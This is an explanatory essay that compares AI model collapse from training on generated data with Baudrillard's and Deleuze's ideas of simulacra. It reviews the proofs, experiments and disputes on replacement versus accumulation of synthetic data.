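# Model collapse and Baudrillard's simulacra: AI trained on AI output as copies of copies

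## Copies, copies of copies and copies without an original

Model collapse is the degradation of programs that generate text or images when successive generations are trained on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought the term into wide use with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. Commentators have since compared it with the simulacra of the French theorist Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007), signs that no longer stand for any original. The comparison usually rests on the phrase "copies of copies", which conflates at least three ideas.

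A generative model is a program that learns the statistical patterns in its training data and uses them to produce new text or images. A language model, for instance, processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) comes next. It writes by repeatedly drawing a likely next word and adding it to the text. Synthetic data are data produced by a generative model and used, deliberately or not, to train another. In this literature, "real data" means only data that no generative model produced; for text, that is writing by people, whether true or false. Developers add model output to training data deliberately when they have a strong model write exercises or sample dialogues for a weaker one to learn from. Model output also gets in by accident, because people post machine-written articles, reviews and pictures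 on the web, and companies collect web pages in bulk for the next model without any reliable way to tell which of them a model wrote.

### The degraded copy

In Book X of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe three beds. The first is the Idea of the bed, or what a bed essentially is. A carpenter builds the second with that Idea in view, and a painter paints the third by looking at the carpenter's bed. Socrates places the painting at the third remove from the truth, which means two steps away, because Greek counting includes the starting point. The painter copies only how the carpenter's bed looks from one side. Most people who speak of copies of copies have in mind something like this chain, which starts with an original and loses something at every link.

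Plato draws a different distinction in the *Sophist*, between a likeness and a semblance, or mere appearance (*phantasma*). A likeness keeps the true proportions of the model in length, breadth and depth and gives each part its proper colour. Sculptors of very large statues make semblances. The head of a colossus is further from the viewer than the feet and would look too small, so they enlarge it to make the statue look right from the ground. A semblance is more than an inaccurate likeness, because the sculptor gets the proportions wrong on purpose to suit a spectator who stands in a particular place.

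### Deleuze and the difference in kind

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze places the distinction between likeness and semblance at the centre of Platonism in *Plato and the Simulacrum* (1983), an essay from his earlier book *Logique du sens*. In his reading, Plato mainly wants to sort rival claimants. When Plato defines the statesman as the shepherd of men, the doctor, the merchant and the labourer all claim to be that too, so he needs a test to tell good claims from bad, and the Idea provides one. A copy, in Deleuze's sense, passes the test because it resembles the Idea internally, in the relations and proportions that make the thing what it is. A simulacrum produces only an outward effect of resemblance, by quite different means from those at work in the model. Daniel W. Smith, in *The Concept of the Simulacrum* (2005), therefore reads Deleuze as treating the distinction between these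 two kinds of image as deeper than the one between original and image.

A Middlebury College teaching page reports a common definition of the simulacrum as a copy of a copy that has drifted so far from its model that it no longer counts as a copy. Deleuze rejects this definition. If we call the simulacrum "a copy of a copy", he writes, "we miss the essential point: the difference in nature between simulacrum and copy". He takes an example from the catechism, in which God made man in his own image and to resemble him, and man, by sinning, lost the resemblance but kept the image. Sinful man is therefore an image without resemblance rather than a degraded copy of God.

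On Deleuze's account, repeated copying never turns a copy into a simulacrum. An apprentice who copies his master's bed badly has still made a bed, and with practice he would make a better one. A scene painter's bed may look perfect from the audience, but improving the painting won't bring it any closer to being something a person can sleep in. Plato wants to suppress simulacra, whereas Deleuze values them because they cast doubt on the whole arrangement of model and copy.

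### Baudrillard's four phases and three orders

Baudrillard uses the same word for another purpose. He writes about consumption, media and power, and asks what happens in a society whose signs no longer refer to anything outside themselves. He proposed two schemes for describing this, which popular accounts often confuse.

One of them concerns the relation between an image and what it shows. Baudrillard (1981), in *Simulacra and simulation*, lists four successive phases, and the religious icon, which he discusses just before, can illustrate each:

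1. The image reflects a "profound reality" (the translation in *Simulacra and Simulations* (1988) has "basic reality"). The icon shows a God who exists. Baudrillard likens such an image to a sacrament.
2. The image masks and distorts that reality. The icon gives a false idea of God, but there is still a God for it to be false about.
3. The image masks the absence of any such reality. Behind the icon there is no God, and the icon hides the fact. Baudrillard calls this sorcery.
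4. The image has no relation to any reality and is "its own pure simulacrum". Nobody can any longer ask what it shows or what it hides. Some commentators put AI pictures here, as *Baudrillard's Four Phases of the Image and the Challenge of AI-Generated Art* does.

Baudrillard places the decisive break between images that distort a reality and images that hide the absence of one. An image that distorts something real leaves the truth in place, because someone could still discover it. He credits the iconoclasts, the Christians who destroyed religious images, with understanding this. In his account, they could have tolerated images that distorted God, but they despaired because they suspected that the images concealed nothing at all.

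The other scheme is historical. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, Baudrillard (1976) divides the centuries since the Renaissance into three orders of simulacra, each with its own way of making things. The counterfeit dominated until the Industrial Revolution. Baroque builders used stucco to imitate velvet curtains, wooden cornices and human flesh, and the imitation depended on a difference between the stucco and the real material. In the industrial era, production replaced the counterfeit. A factory makes any number of identical, equivalent objects, none of which is the original of the others. Baudrillard contrasts the automaton of the old courts, which played draughts and invited comparison with a living man, with the robot, which works and doesn't need to look like anyone. In the present order, simulation, a model or code generates variants with small, regulated differences. His favourite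 examples are DNA and the binary digit.

Baudrillard's phases and orders do not correspond to each other. A mass-produced chair belongs to the order of production, but it does not mask or distort anything, because it is not a picture of anything. Middlebury College nevertheless describes that order as one in which copies mask an underlying reality. Shapiro, in *The Third Order of Simulacra*, explains simulation in the words Baudrillard used for the image that masks an absence. Baudrillard is partly to blame for the confusion, because he calls Disneyland a simulation "of the third order" and then describes it as hiding an absence, which is the third phase.

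### When the model comes first

Usually, somebody surveys a territory and then draws the map. Baudrillard calls the reversal of this order "precession". He begins with a fable by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's cartographers draw a map so detailed that it covers the ground exactly, and the map falls to shreds as the empire declines. In Baudrillard's version, the map comes first and the territory rots. He then abandons even this version, because it still assumes that one can tell the map from the territory. He describes simulation as "the generation by models of a real without origin or reality: a hyperreal".

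Baudrillard's discussion of opinion polls makes this idea easier to picture. He holds that the question in a poll already induces its answer. For example, a polling firm might write a question with four possible replies, and people who had no settled view choose one of them. Newspapers print the totals as public opinion, politicians adjust to them, and the next poll questions a public that has heard all this. Nobody has faked anything, but many respondents had no earlier opinion in that form for the poll to get right or wrong. Baudrillard describes public opinion as "not an unreal but a hyperreal political substance", so "hyperreal" does not simply mean fake. He draws on a dictionary to make a similar point about illness. A man who pretends to be ill can simply stay in bed, but a man who simulates an illness brings on some of the symptoms, and his doctor can no longer say whether he is ill.

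Polling supports only part of the theory, though. Survey researchers put two wordings of a question to two random halves of a sample and measure the gap, so they know that wording shifts answers. A poll does shape what it is meant to measure, but people can still find out by how much.

### A photocopy, Disneyland and a clone

A photocopy of a photocopy has an original, the sheet that someone first copied. Anyone who has that sheet can measure a copy's fidelity to it by counting the letters that have become illegible or by comparing scans of both pages point by point. If the sheet goes missing, nobody can measure the loss directly, but the loss still has a definite size, and a good early copy would allow an estimate. Plato's chain of beds has the same structure. For Deleuze, the tenth copy is still a copy, however degraded. On Baudrillard's list of phases, it gets no further than distortion,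 because there is still an original for it to distort.

Parts of Disneyland do have originals. A visitor could compare its frontier town with photographs of real ones and list the errors. Baudrillard is not interested in such errors. He claims that the park, by being so openly imaginary, persuades people that everything outside it is real, when Los Angeles and the America around it already belong to the hyperreal. The park's original would then be a country that is itself a kind of Disneyland, and comparing the two would settle nothing. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this claim, and Baudrillard does not suggest one. He is also careless with the facts he gives. The same passage repeats the legend that Walt Disney was frozen to await resurrection, but his family had him cremated in 1966.

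"Clone Story", a chapter of the same book, opens with another false report, that a child in the United States had grown from a single cell of its father. The argument doesn't depend on the report. Baudrillard denies that the donor of the cell is an original in any sense that matters, although a biologist would call the donor the original and could measure the clone's fidelity by sequencing both genomes and counting the differences. For Baudrillard, donor and clone both come from the genetic formula, and once people take the formula for the whole of a person, the donor is merely the earlier specimen. He writes of "a precession of the genetic model over all possible bodies". He is extending the German critic Walter Benjamin, who argued that a work of art loses its aura, its singular presence in one place and time, when machines reproduce it. Baudrillard adds that things designed from the start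 for unlimited reproduction never had an original.

Baudrillard's own evidence makes it doubtful that this holds for people. He quotes a Professor A. Jacquard, who explains that a particular sperm and a particular egg fixed his own genetic inheritance once and for all. The formula therefore has an origin outside itself.

Baudrillard's worry about cloning differs from the problem with a chain of photocopies, in which later copies are worse. He is disturbed by a series that neither deteriorates nor varies, "I + I + I + I", and compares it with cancer, the endless multiplication of one cell. Loss of quality plays almost no part in his account. He remarks that a fragment of a hologram may reproduce the whole with somewhat less definition, but he doesn't develop the point.

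### Thinking machines, and whether the real can be missing

Baudrillard also wrote about artificial intelligence directly. "Xerox and Infinity", an essay of 1988 that he later collected in *The Transparency of Evil*, asks why people want thinking machines in the first place, and Baudrillard (1988), in *Video World and Fractal Subject*, gives the argument in a few lines. People dream of intelligent machines because they secretly doubt their own intelligence, or because they are sinking under a monstrous and useless excess of it and want to hand it over to something they can play with and laugh at. What the machines provide is a performance of thinking, and people would sooner watch the performance than think. He adds that a user and a terminal form an integrated circuit in which nobody can say which qualities belong to the man and which to the machine. All of this concerns machines and their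 users. Machines that learn from one another's output do not come into it. (Some writers on AI now use "simulacra" for the characters that a language model plays in conversation, which is a different use of the word.)

It is unclear how Baudrillard could know that the real has gone. To say that Los Angeles is "no longer real", he needs some idea of what a real Los Angeles was like and some way of comparing the present city with it. If he has these, the real is not lost. Middlebury College raises the same problem about artifice, which a person can recognise only against some sense of reality. It also gives the usual reply, that Baudrillard is claiming we have lost the ability to make sense of the distinction between reality and artifice, not that culture has become artificial.

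*Symbolic Exchange and Death* gives the reply some support. In it, Baudrillard treats "the real" as a product of history, as old as modern science, and defines it as "that of which it is possible to provide an equivalent reproduction". He also warns against nostalgia for the feudal and caste societies in which signs were certain, because they were brutal hierarchies. Mike Gane and Nicholas Gane, who introduce the 2017 edition, complain that both his supporters and his critics tend to read the chapter on simulacra by itself and so miss that hyperreality is one part of a longer history of value. On this reading, Baudrillard is describing the end of one relation between signs and things, which a historian can do without claiming to stand outside all signs.

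The reply makes Baudrillard consistent, but it also means he is no longer making a claim about Los Angeles. If what we have lost is a distinction, no comparison between a sign and a thing can count for or against him. He also doesn't keep to this position. In one of his best-known thought experiments, he invites the reader to stage a fake hold-up with harmless weapons and a trustworthy hostage. He predicts that it will fail as a fake because a policeman will really fire and a customer will really die of a heart attack. He takes this to show that the established order can see nothing but the real, but the example also shows that he can still distinguish real events from pretended ones.

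## What Shumailov and colleagues proved and measured

The researchers who named model collapse thought of a copy in the ordinary sense, as a degraded version of an original. They announced their first results on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by computer-security researchers at Cambridge, and credited the writer Ted Chiang with noting earlier that copies of copies get worse. In their example, a model trained on Mozart produces music a bit like Mozart's but duller, which they called Salieri. The next model is trained on this Salieri, and they asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like.

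Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues originally called the effect "model dementia" in *The Curse of Recursion*, a May 2023 preprint, but changed the name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. Their 2024 *Nature* version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave a more general theorem but reported the same language experiment.

### Two stages and three errors

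Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the tails of the original distribution, which contain its rare cases. For a model of English, the tails would include minority dialects and facts that only a handful of pages mention. In late collapse, the model converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

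Shumailov and colleagues also write that models trained on the output of earlier models "mis-perceive reality", where "reality" means the distribution of the original data. They don't test whether the models' statements are true.

The authors trace the process to three kinds of error. The main one, statistical approximation error, arises because every sample is finite and may miss something. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. If the data have two peaks and someone fits a single bell curve to them, the curve will put a lot of probability in the gap between the peaks, however many data there are. On its own, this does its damage only once, because a single bell curve fits the output of a single bell curve perfectly. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Even a large enough network with unlimited data may end up with a poor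 fit, because the training algorithm favours some solutions over others. (The preprint did not yet list this one separately.)

In Shumailov and colleagues' general scheme, each new dataset can mix the new model's output, in proportion α, with the previous generation's data (β) and the original data (γ). Both of the article's proofs set β and γ to zero, so each model learns only from the output of the one before. *Nature* first printed this condition as α = γ = 0, which would have excluded the new model's output from the data. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrected the condition in March and changed nothing else.

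The article's opening diagram shows a process that the proofs do not cover. According to its caption, each generation's output is added to the earlier data, the next model trains on the combination, and this is what happens on the internet. Much of the later dispute about the paper concerns the difference between this process and the one in the proofs.

### Ten balls in a bag

The first proof can be illustrated with a bag of ten balls, each a different colour. Someone draws a ball, writes down its colour, puts it back, and does this ten times. They then fill a second bag with ten balls in the colours on the list and start again. The chance of missing a given colour is 0.9 on any one draw and 0.9^10, or about 0.35, on all ten, so the second bag holds about 6.5 colours on average. The second bag matches the list exactly, so the loss comes from the random draws and not from copying errors. A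 lost colour can't return, because every ball in a new bag copies one in the old bag.

The tail of a distribution disappears first because a random sample is more likely to miss rare outcomes. An outcome of probability q is missing from M draws with probability (1 − q)^M. A word that makes up one thousandth of a language has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000 words. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

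Shumailov and colleagues print a different figure, 1 − q, for the probability of drawing no examples "at some generation". This is the correct probability that the outcome eventually disappears if the chain runs forever, though it looks like a slip because it is also the chance of missing the outcome in a single draw. A colour's expected share of the next bag equals its share of the present one, so its expected share stays at q. Its actual share must eventually be everything or nothing, so the colour must fill the whole bag with probability q. Each of the ten colours therefore has a one in ten chance of being the last. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derive the same figure for two outcomes.

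The chain has to end on a single colour because every round has some chance that all ten draws come out the same, and that chance never falls below a fixed minimum. With five red balls and five blue ones, it is 1 in 512. Once all ten draws match, every later bag is identical. With ten balls, reaching a single colour takes between 17 and 18 rounds on average, mostly because colours drop out one or two at a time. Population geneticists use the same model to explain how a small population loses gene variants without selection.

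The proof does not establish how long this takes with realistic amounts of data. Suresh and colleagues found that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus. Their bound guarantees a probability above 99.99% that a word that occurred 1,000 times remains after 100 generations, but only about 10% for a word that occurred ten times.

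### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The second proof deals with continuous quantities. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, calculates their mean and variance, draws 100 new numbers from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeats the process.

The mean drifts randomly from one generation to the next. The average of 100 draws differs from the mean of the curve by a random error, and the expected square of that error is one hundredth of the variance. The next generation starts from the wrong mean and adds its own error. Errors in either direction are equally likely, but nothing pulls the mean back, and the expected squares add up. After 100 generations, the expected squared drift equals the original variance.

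Each generation's variance estimate is unbiased, so the average variance over many separate runs stays at its original value. But the errors multiply, so the variance shrinks in a typical run, just as a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. With 100 samples per generation, the exact recursion that Suresh and colleagues give implies a typical loss of about 1% per generation. After 100 generations, the typical variance is about 0.36 of the original. About one run in four has a larger variance than the original by then, and a few have a much larger one, which keeps the average up.

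| Generation | Expected squared drift of the mean | Variance averaged over all runs | Variance in a typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.00004 |

(All values are multiples of the original variance, with 100 samples per generation.)

The theorem in *Nature* covers any original data that vary at all, in any number of dimensions, provided the sample size stays fixed. Under these conditions, the variance goes to zero with probability one, and the expected distance between the latest curve and the original distribution grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues use the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. For two one-dimensional bell curves, it is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations.

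The tails do vanish, but the models move ever further from the original because their mean wanders, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Only the first term of the distance, the gap between the means, can grow without limit. They write that the second term goes to zero, which can't be right, since a curve with no spread left still differs from the original by the whole of the original's standard deviation. But their argument only needs that term to stay bounded, and it does.

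Suresh and colleagues prove that in any single run the mean eventually settles down, because the shrinking variance makes its steps smaller. The distance it wanders, averaged over all runs, keeps growing only because of rare runs in which the variance becomes very large and the mean moves far away. The statement in *Nature* that the approximation diverges "arbitrarily far" is therefore true of the average but not of almost any actual chain. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are what matter in practice, since nobody can afford to train many chains of large models and average them. If so, the vanishing variance is the more important half of the theorem.

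In the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues calculate that the expected distance stays finite if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. For example, with samples of 100, 400, 900 and so on, the expected squared drift of the mean never exceeds 1.7% of the original variance.

The preprint's clearest cases of late collapse come from two kinds of small model that are more complicated than one bell curve. The first was a mixture of two bell curves, sampled 1,000 times per generation. By generation 50 the two clusters were far from their original positions, and by generation 2,000 the mixture had shrunk almost to a point. The second was a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into images, which learned from handwritten digits. By generation 20 its images looked like a blend of all the digits.

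### Church towers and jackrabbits

For the language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million adjustable numbers that Meta released in 2022. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller body of text, in this case a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2.

They measured the results by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain about the next token (a word or fragment of a word) as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Before fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2. Training on the real articles lowered it to 34.

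To produce the next generation's data, Shumailov and colleagues cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They continued to the ninth generation and repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds. They tested every model on real Wikipedia text.

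They tried two settings. In one, each model trained for five passes, with no original data after the first generation. In the other, each model trained for ten passes, and each generation's data included a random 10% of the original. Without original data, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues read the plateau off the plot as 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, or roughly 38 to 51. With 10% kept, the damage was much smaller. The plot for that setting spans only 32 to 42, and Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss as minor. The settings also differ in the number of passes, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of keeping original data.

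The article confusingly gives the loss without original data as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These can't be levels of perplexity, because the model trained on real data already had a perplexity of 34 and the plot's labels run from 35 to 60. They might be the size of the increase. That would put perplexity at 54 to 62, around the top of the scale, and so would describe the worst generations rather than the plateau. The 2025 correction did not change the sentence.

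The best-known result is a single example, in which the models continued a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The first model, trained on real text, continued with revival architecture and an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". Generation 1 produced text about St Peter's Basilica in Rome, or in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages. Generation 9 returned briefly to architecture and then listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. One prompt doesn't show how common such failures were. The first model's text also contradicted itself about dates, so there were errors before any model was trained on generated text.

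Shumailov and colleagues also measured how probable the text written by later generations was under the first model. More and more of it consisted of sequences with high probability, as the loss of tails predicts. But the later models also produced a growing number of sequences that were extremely improbable under the first model, which the researchers say it would "never" have produced. (Strictly, a language model gives every sequence some probability, however tiny.) The later models lost some of the original tail and developed a new one made of their own errors, which presumably includes the jackrabbits with blue tails.

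The bag of balls can produce only the first effect, because drawing balls never adds a colour. The new errors arise only when a model fills in what it has not seen, so they depend on errors of expressivity and learning as well as on finite samples. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight rival definitions of collapse. They think the language result meets the definition concerning invented data but not the one concerning lost tails.

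The jackrabbit text also repeats itself, and small language models often get stuck in repetition anyway. To test whether this explained the decline, Shumailov and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. The models then produced less probable continuations, the next generations did even worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. But a strong penalty also distorts the training data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of recursive training.

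I would add a difficulty about how the models wrote.

The proofs assume random draws, but the experiment used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step and picks the best one at the end. Beam search favours probable text, so some of the shift towards probable sequences may come from it rather than from the finite samples in the proofs.

### How far the result reaches

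Other features of the experiment worked against collapse. Every generation started from a model already trained on human text, and Shumailov and colleagues expected fine-tuning to change it only moderately. In the preprint, they wrote that fine-tuned models showed "only early signs of model collapse". The *Nature* article omits that remark and states that collapse occurs, although it reports the same experiment. After nine generations, OPT-125m was not producing a single repeated output, or anything close to it.

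Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily show collapse in larger language models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. The paper therefore has no evidence of collapse in such models. It came out in 2024, but its experiments were already in the 2023 preprint, and they used a model that was small even when Meta released it and is very old by the standards of late 2026. Researchers still build on the work. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), for example, follows the same approach for its single-model experiments.

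Shumailov and colleagues want developers to preserve the original human data and to make sure that new text not written by models remains available. They argue that rare events matter for fairness because these events often concern marginalised groups. They also see a "first mover advantage" for companies that collected web text before language models became popular. Latecomers would need to know which pages a model wrote, and the researchers say it is unclear how anyone could track this at scale. They suggest that those who build and deploy models share information about where text comes from.

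The experiment supports the advice to keep human data, since even 10% made a large difference. It doesn't show how much new human text developers need, because neither setting added any. Shumailov thinks ordinary users are unlikely to notice model collapse, Dhar reports in *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, because companies that sell AI tools check closely for drift in their data and would catch problems early. He expects more trouble for individuals who build models on a smaller scale.

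## When training on model output leads to collapse and when it does not

In both of Shumailov and colleagues' proofs, each model learns only from the latest synthetic data, a setup researchers call replacement. Under accumulation, new synthetic data are added to the earlier data, which remain available for training. Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, because releasing a model doesn't remove earlier data.

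### Replacement and accumulation

Suppose someone estimates the mean of a quantity with variance σ² from n numbers in each generation. The first generation averages n real data points, so its expected squared error is σ²/n. Under replacement, as with the refitted bell curve, random error in each later generation adds another σ²/n, so the expected squared error after k generations is kσ²/n.

Under accumulation, the kth batch makes up 1/k of the pool. The older batches average out to the previous estimate, so the new batch shifts that estimate by 1/k of its own random error. The expected square of this shift is σ²/(nk²). Over k generations, these expected squares add up to σ²/n times (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), and the sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

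| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.0163 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.075 | 0.0164 |

(Expected squared error of the mean, in multiples of σ², with n = 100.)

The middle column addresses the objection that accumulation does better only because later models have more data. Here the kth model learns from k times n new numbers, all generated by the model before it. The error grows much more slowly than under ordinary replacement, but it never stops growing. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) prove the π²/6 bound for linear regression and report the same three patterns in that setting.

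In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues consider a bell curve whose mean and variance are both estimated from data that accumulates over generations, and derive the exact limit of the average variance. With 100 numbers per generation, it settles at about 98.4% of the original, even though the share of real data in the pool falls towards zero.

Accumulation also keeps rare outcomes from being lost permanently. If the first bag of ten coloured balls stays in the pool, no colour can vanish from the pool. A colour's share may shrink, and a model that learns from a limited sample may miss it, but a later sample can include it again.

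### Language models trained both ways

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested replacing data against accumulating it on TinyStories, a dataset of about 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from a machine. The researchers trained small language models from scratch, with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original, and the researchers either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data.

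The smallest model began with a loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 1.82 on held-out stories, or a perplexity of about 6. By the fourth generation, the loss had risen to 2.39 under replacement and fallen to 1.74 under accumulation. By the tenth, it had reached 2.91 under replacement, a perplexity of about 18. One larger model produced the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant" after eight generations of replacement. Enlarging the replacement datasets to match the accumulated ones lowered the fourth-generation loss to 2.18, so more data limited the increase but didn't prevent it. The improvement under accumulation is harder to interpret, since those later models also trained for more steps.

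The way the models generated text also mattered. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the smallest model favour likely words more strongly, the loss rose to 5.82 by generation four under replacement but stayed at 1.75 under accumulation. This strengthens the suspicion that beam search, which also favours likely text, worsened the results for OPT-125m.

Their image experiment was less reassuring. When they trained variational autoencoders on photographs of celebrities' faces, the error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories, a kind of loss that average error may not show. The last model trained under accumulation rarely generated glasses or hats, though it could still reconstruct them when given a photograph that contained them.

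Kazdan and colleagues tested larger models. They fine-tuned the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 on about 12,500 examples from an Nvidia dataset of instructions and answers. Over ten generations, all three versions got worse when new data replaced the old, and stayed stable when data accumulated. They also tried a compromise that keeps all the data but trains each model on a sample of fixed size, since computing budgets may not grow as fast as the web. Across five kinds of task, the loss under this compromise was between those of the other two methods and usually levelled off.

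Kazdan and colleagues also varied the mix of real and synthetic data for the 2-billion-parameter version. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones helped. With more real examples, synthetic data nearly always hurt, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixed one that contained ten times as many real examples. So for a developer with plenty of human data, adding synthetic data can make the model worse, even if it doesn't cause collapse.

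### Harm that does not grow

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They study regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data as the total grows without limit. If the synthetic share stays fixed and the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule, adding more of the same mixture cannot remove the extra error, which approaches the square of that share times the size of the mismatch.

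Suppose we estimate a mean from data in which 1% of the numbers come from a synthetic source whose mean is one standard deviation (σ) too high. The overall average will then be 0.01σ too high, however many numbers there are. Its squared error can't fall below 0.0001σ², which an average of 10,000 real numbers would achieve. With a million numbers, deleting the synthetic 1% would give a more accurate average. Dohmatob and colleagues mention 1% as an example of a harmful share, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their result with 0.1%, but the formula has no threshold. The harm at 0.1% is a hundredth of the harm at 1%.

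They also find that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more. Once models are large enough to fit their training data exactly, making them larger can reduce the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

This is consistent with the π²/6 bound. After 100 generations of accumulation with 100 numbers each, the pool holds 10,000 numbers, but the estimate is only about as accurate as an average of 61 real ones. An average of 10,000 real numbers would have a squared error about 160 times smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call this an escape from collapse because the error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues would call it collapse because more data no longer improves the estimate.

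Accumulation isn't always safe either. In *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), Barzilai and Shamir study maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. Under standard assumptions, accumulation avoids collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, and the sample size needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. They also construct cases without those assumptions, where maximum likelihood works well on real data but collapses arbitrarily fast on accumulated synthetic data. These cases are artificial, but they rule out any general theorem that keeping old data is enough to prevent collapse.

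### Eight definitions and one disputed plot

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers on model collapse by hand to arrive at their eight definitions. The accumulated bell curve from the first example meets some of them and fails others:

| Definition of collapse | Bell curve under accumulation, 100 numbers per generation |
|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically | No, unless a 64% rise counts |
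| Error rises at all | Yes |
| Error grows without limit | No |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | No; on average it settles 1.6% lower |
| Extra data help less than real data would | Yes |
| Separate peaks merge or vanish | Does not apply, as there is only one peak |
| The tails disappear | No, though they may thin slightly |
| The model invents data unlike the original | Does not apply, as a bell curve gives every value some probability |

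The researchers' best example of the resulting confusion is a plot from a 2023 paper by Alemohammad and colleagues, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. (MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease.) The plot tracks a generator of face pictures trained on a fixed set of real pictures and a growing set of synthetic ones. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted any rise as collapse, so they concluded that fixed real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a plateau in the same curve and concluded that accumulation avoids collapse, because they counted only a rise without limit.

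The doubling matters to anyone who wants good pictures, whether or not they call it collapse. But a curve that has levelled off is poor evidence that further decline is inevitable.

### How long it takes

Even when each generation's data replaces the last, complete collapse may take a very long time. Schaeffer and colleagues use the bag-of-balls example to estimate that the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of data points times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They write that with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

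The entropy factor looks wrong when there are many outcomes. In the population geneticists' version of the model, the average time is at most about twice the number of draws, however many colours the bag starts with. The argument still works without the entropy factor, though, because even two quadrillion generations is out of reach.

The remark about the onset is more misleading. A phrase that occurs once in a corpus has a 37% chance of being missing from a random resample of the same size, whether the corpus holds a thousand phrases or a quadrillion. Total collapse takes longer in a larger corpus, but when each generation's output replaces the previous data, the rarest material starts to disappear in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves forecast that some real tail data will be lost, say that nobody knows how much or how fast, and warn that the harm often falls on particular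 groups.

### How little outside data is enough

Most experiments with accumulation add no new real data after the start, whereas people continue to write new text. In *Lost in Retraining* (2025), since published in *Physical Review Letters*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi study how much a small amount of outside data helps when each round otherwise discards the old data. They use exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution for counts. In several of their examples, one outside data point per round prevents collapse, even when the model contributes arbitrarily many of its own.

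The outside point pulls the estimate back a little each round. When someone estimates a mean with known variance, this pull balances the random drift at an expected squared error of about σ²/2, whether the model adds a hundred numbers per round or a million. Because the error stays finite, collapse in the strict sense doesn't happen, but the estimate is no more accurate than the average of two real observations.

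A prior, meaning a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, can have a similar effect. It prevents collapse in one of Jangjoo and colleagues' models of interacting magnetic spins but not in their Poisson example, where the counts still go to zero unless outside data arrive. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and work in a very different regime. The paper therefore does not show that one human sentence per training run would protect a language model.

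In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a bell curve that is repeatedly refitted to a pool that keeps all earlier data and adds batches of real and synthetic data. They assume that whoever fits the curve can't tell the real numbers from the synthetic ones, which is roughly the position of a company that collects web pages. For each round, they multiply the fraction of the new batch that is real by that batch's share of the whole pool. The estimates converge to the true values if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit.

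With batches of equal size, the new batch makes up about 1/t of the pool in round t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so any fixed real share is enough, even 1%. The real share can even shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough, for example like 1/log t but not like 1/√t.

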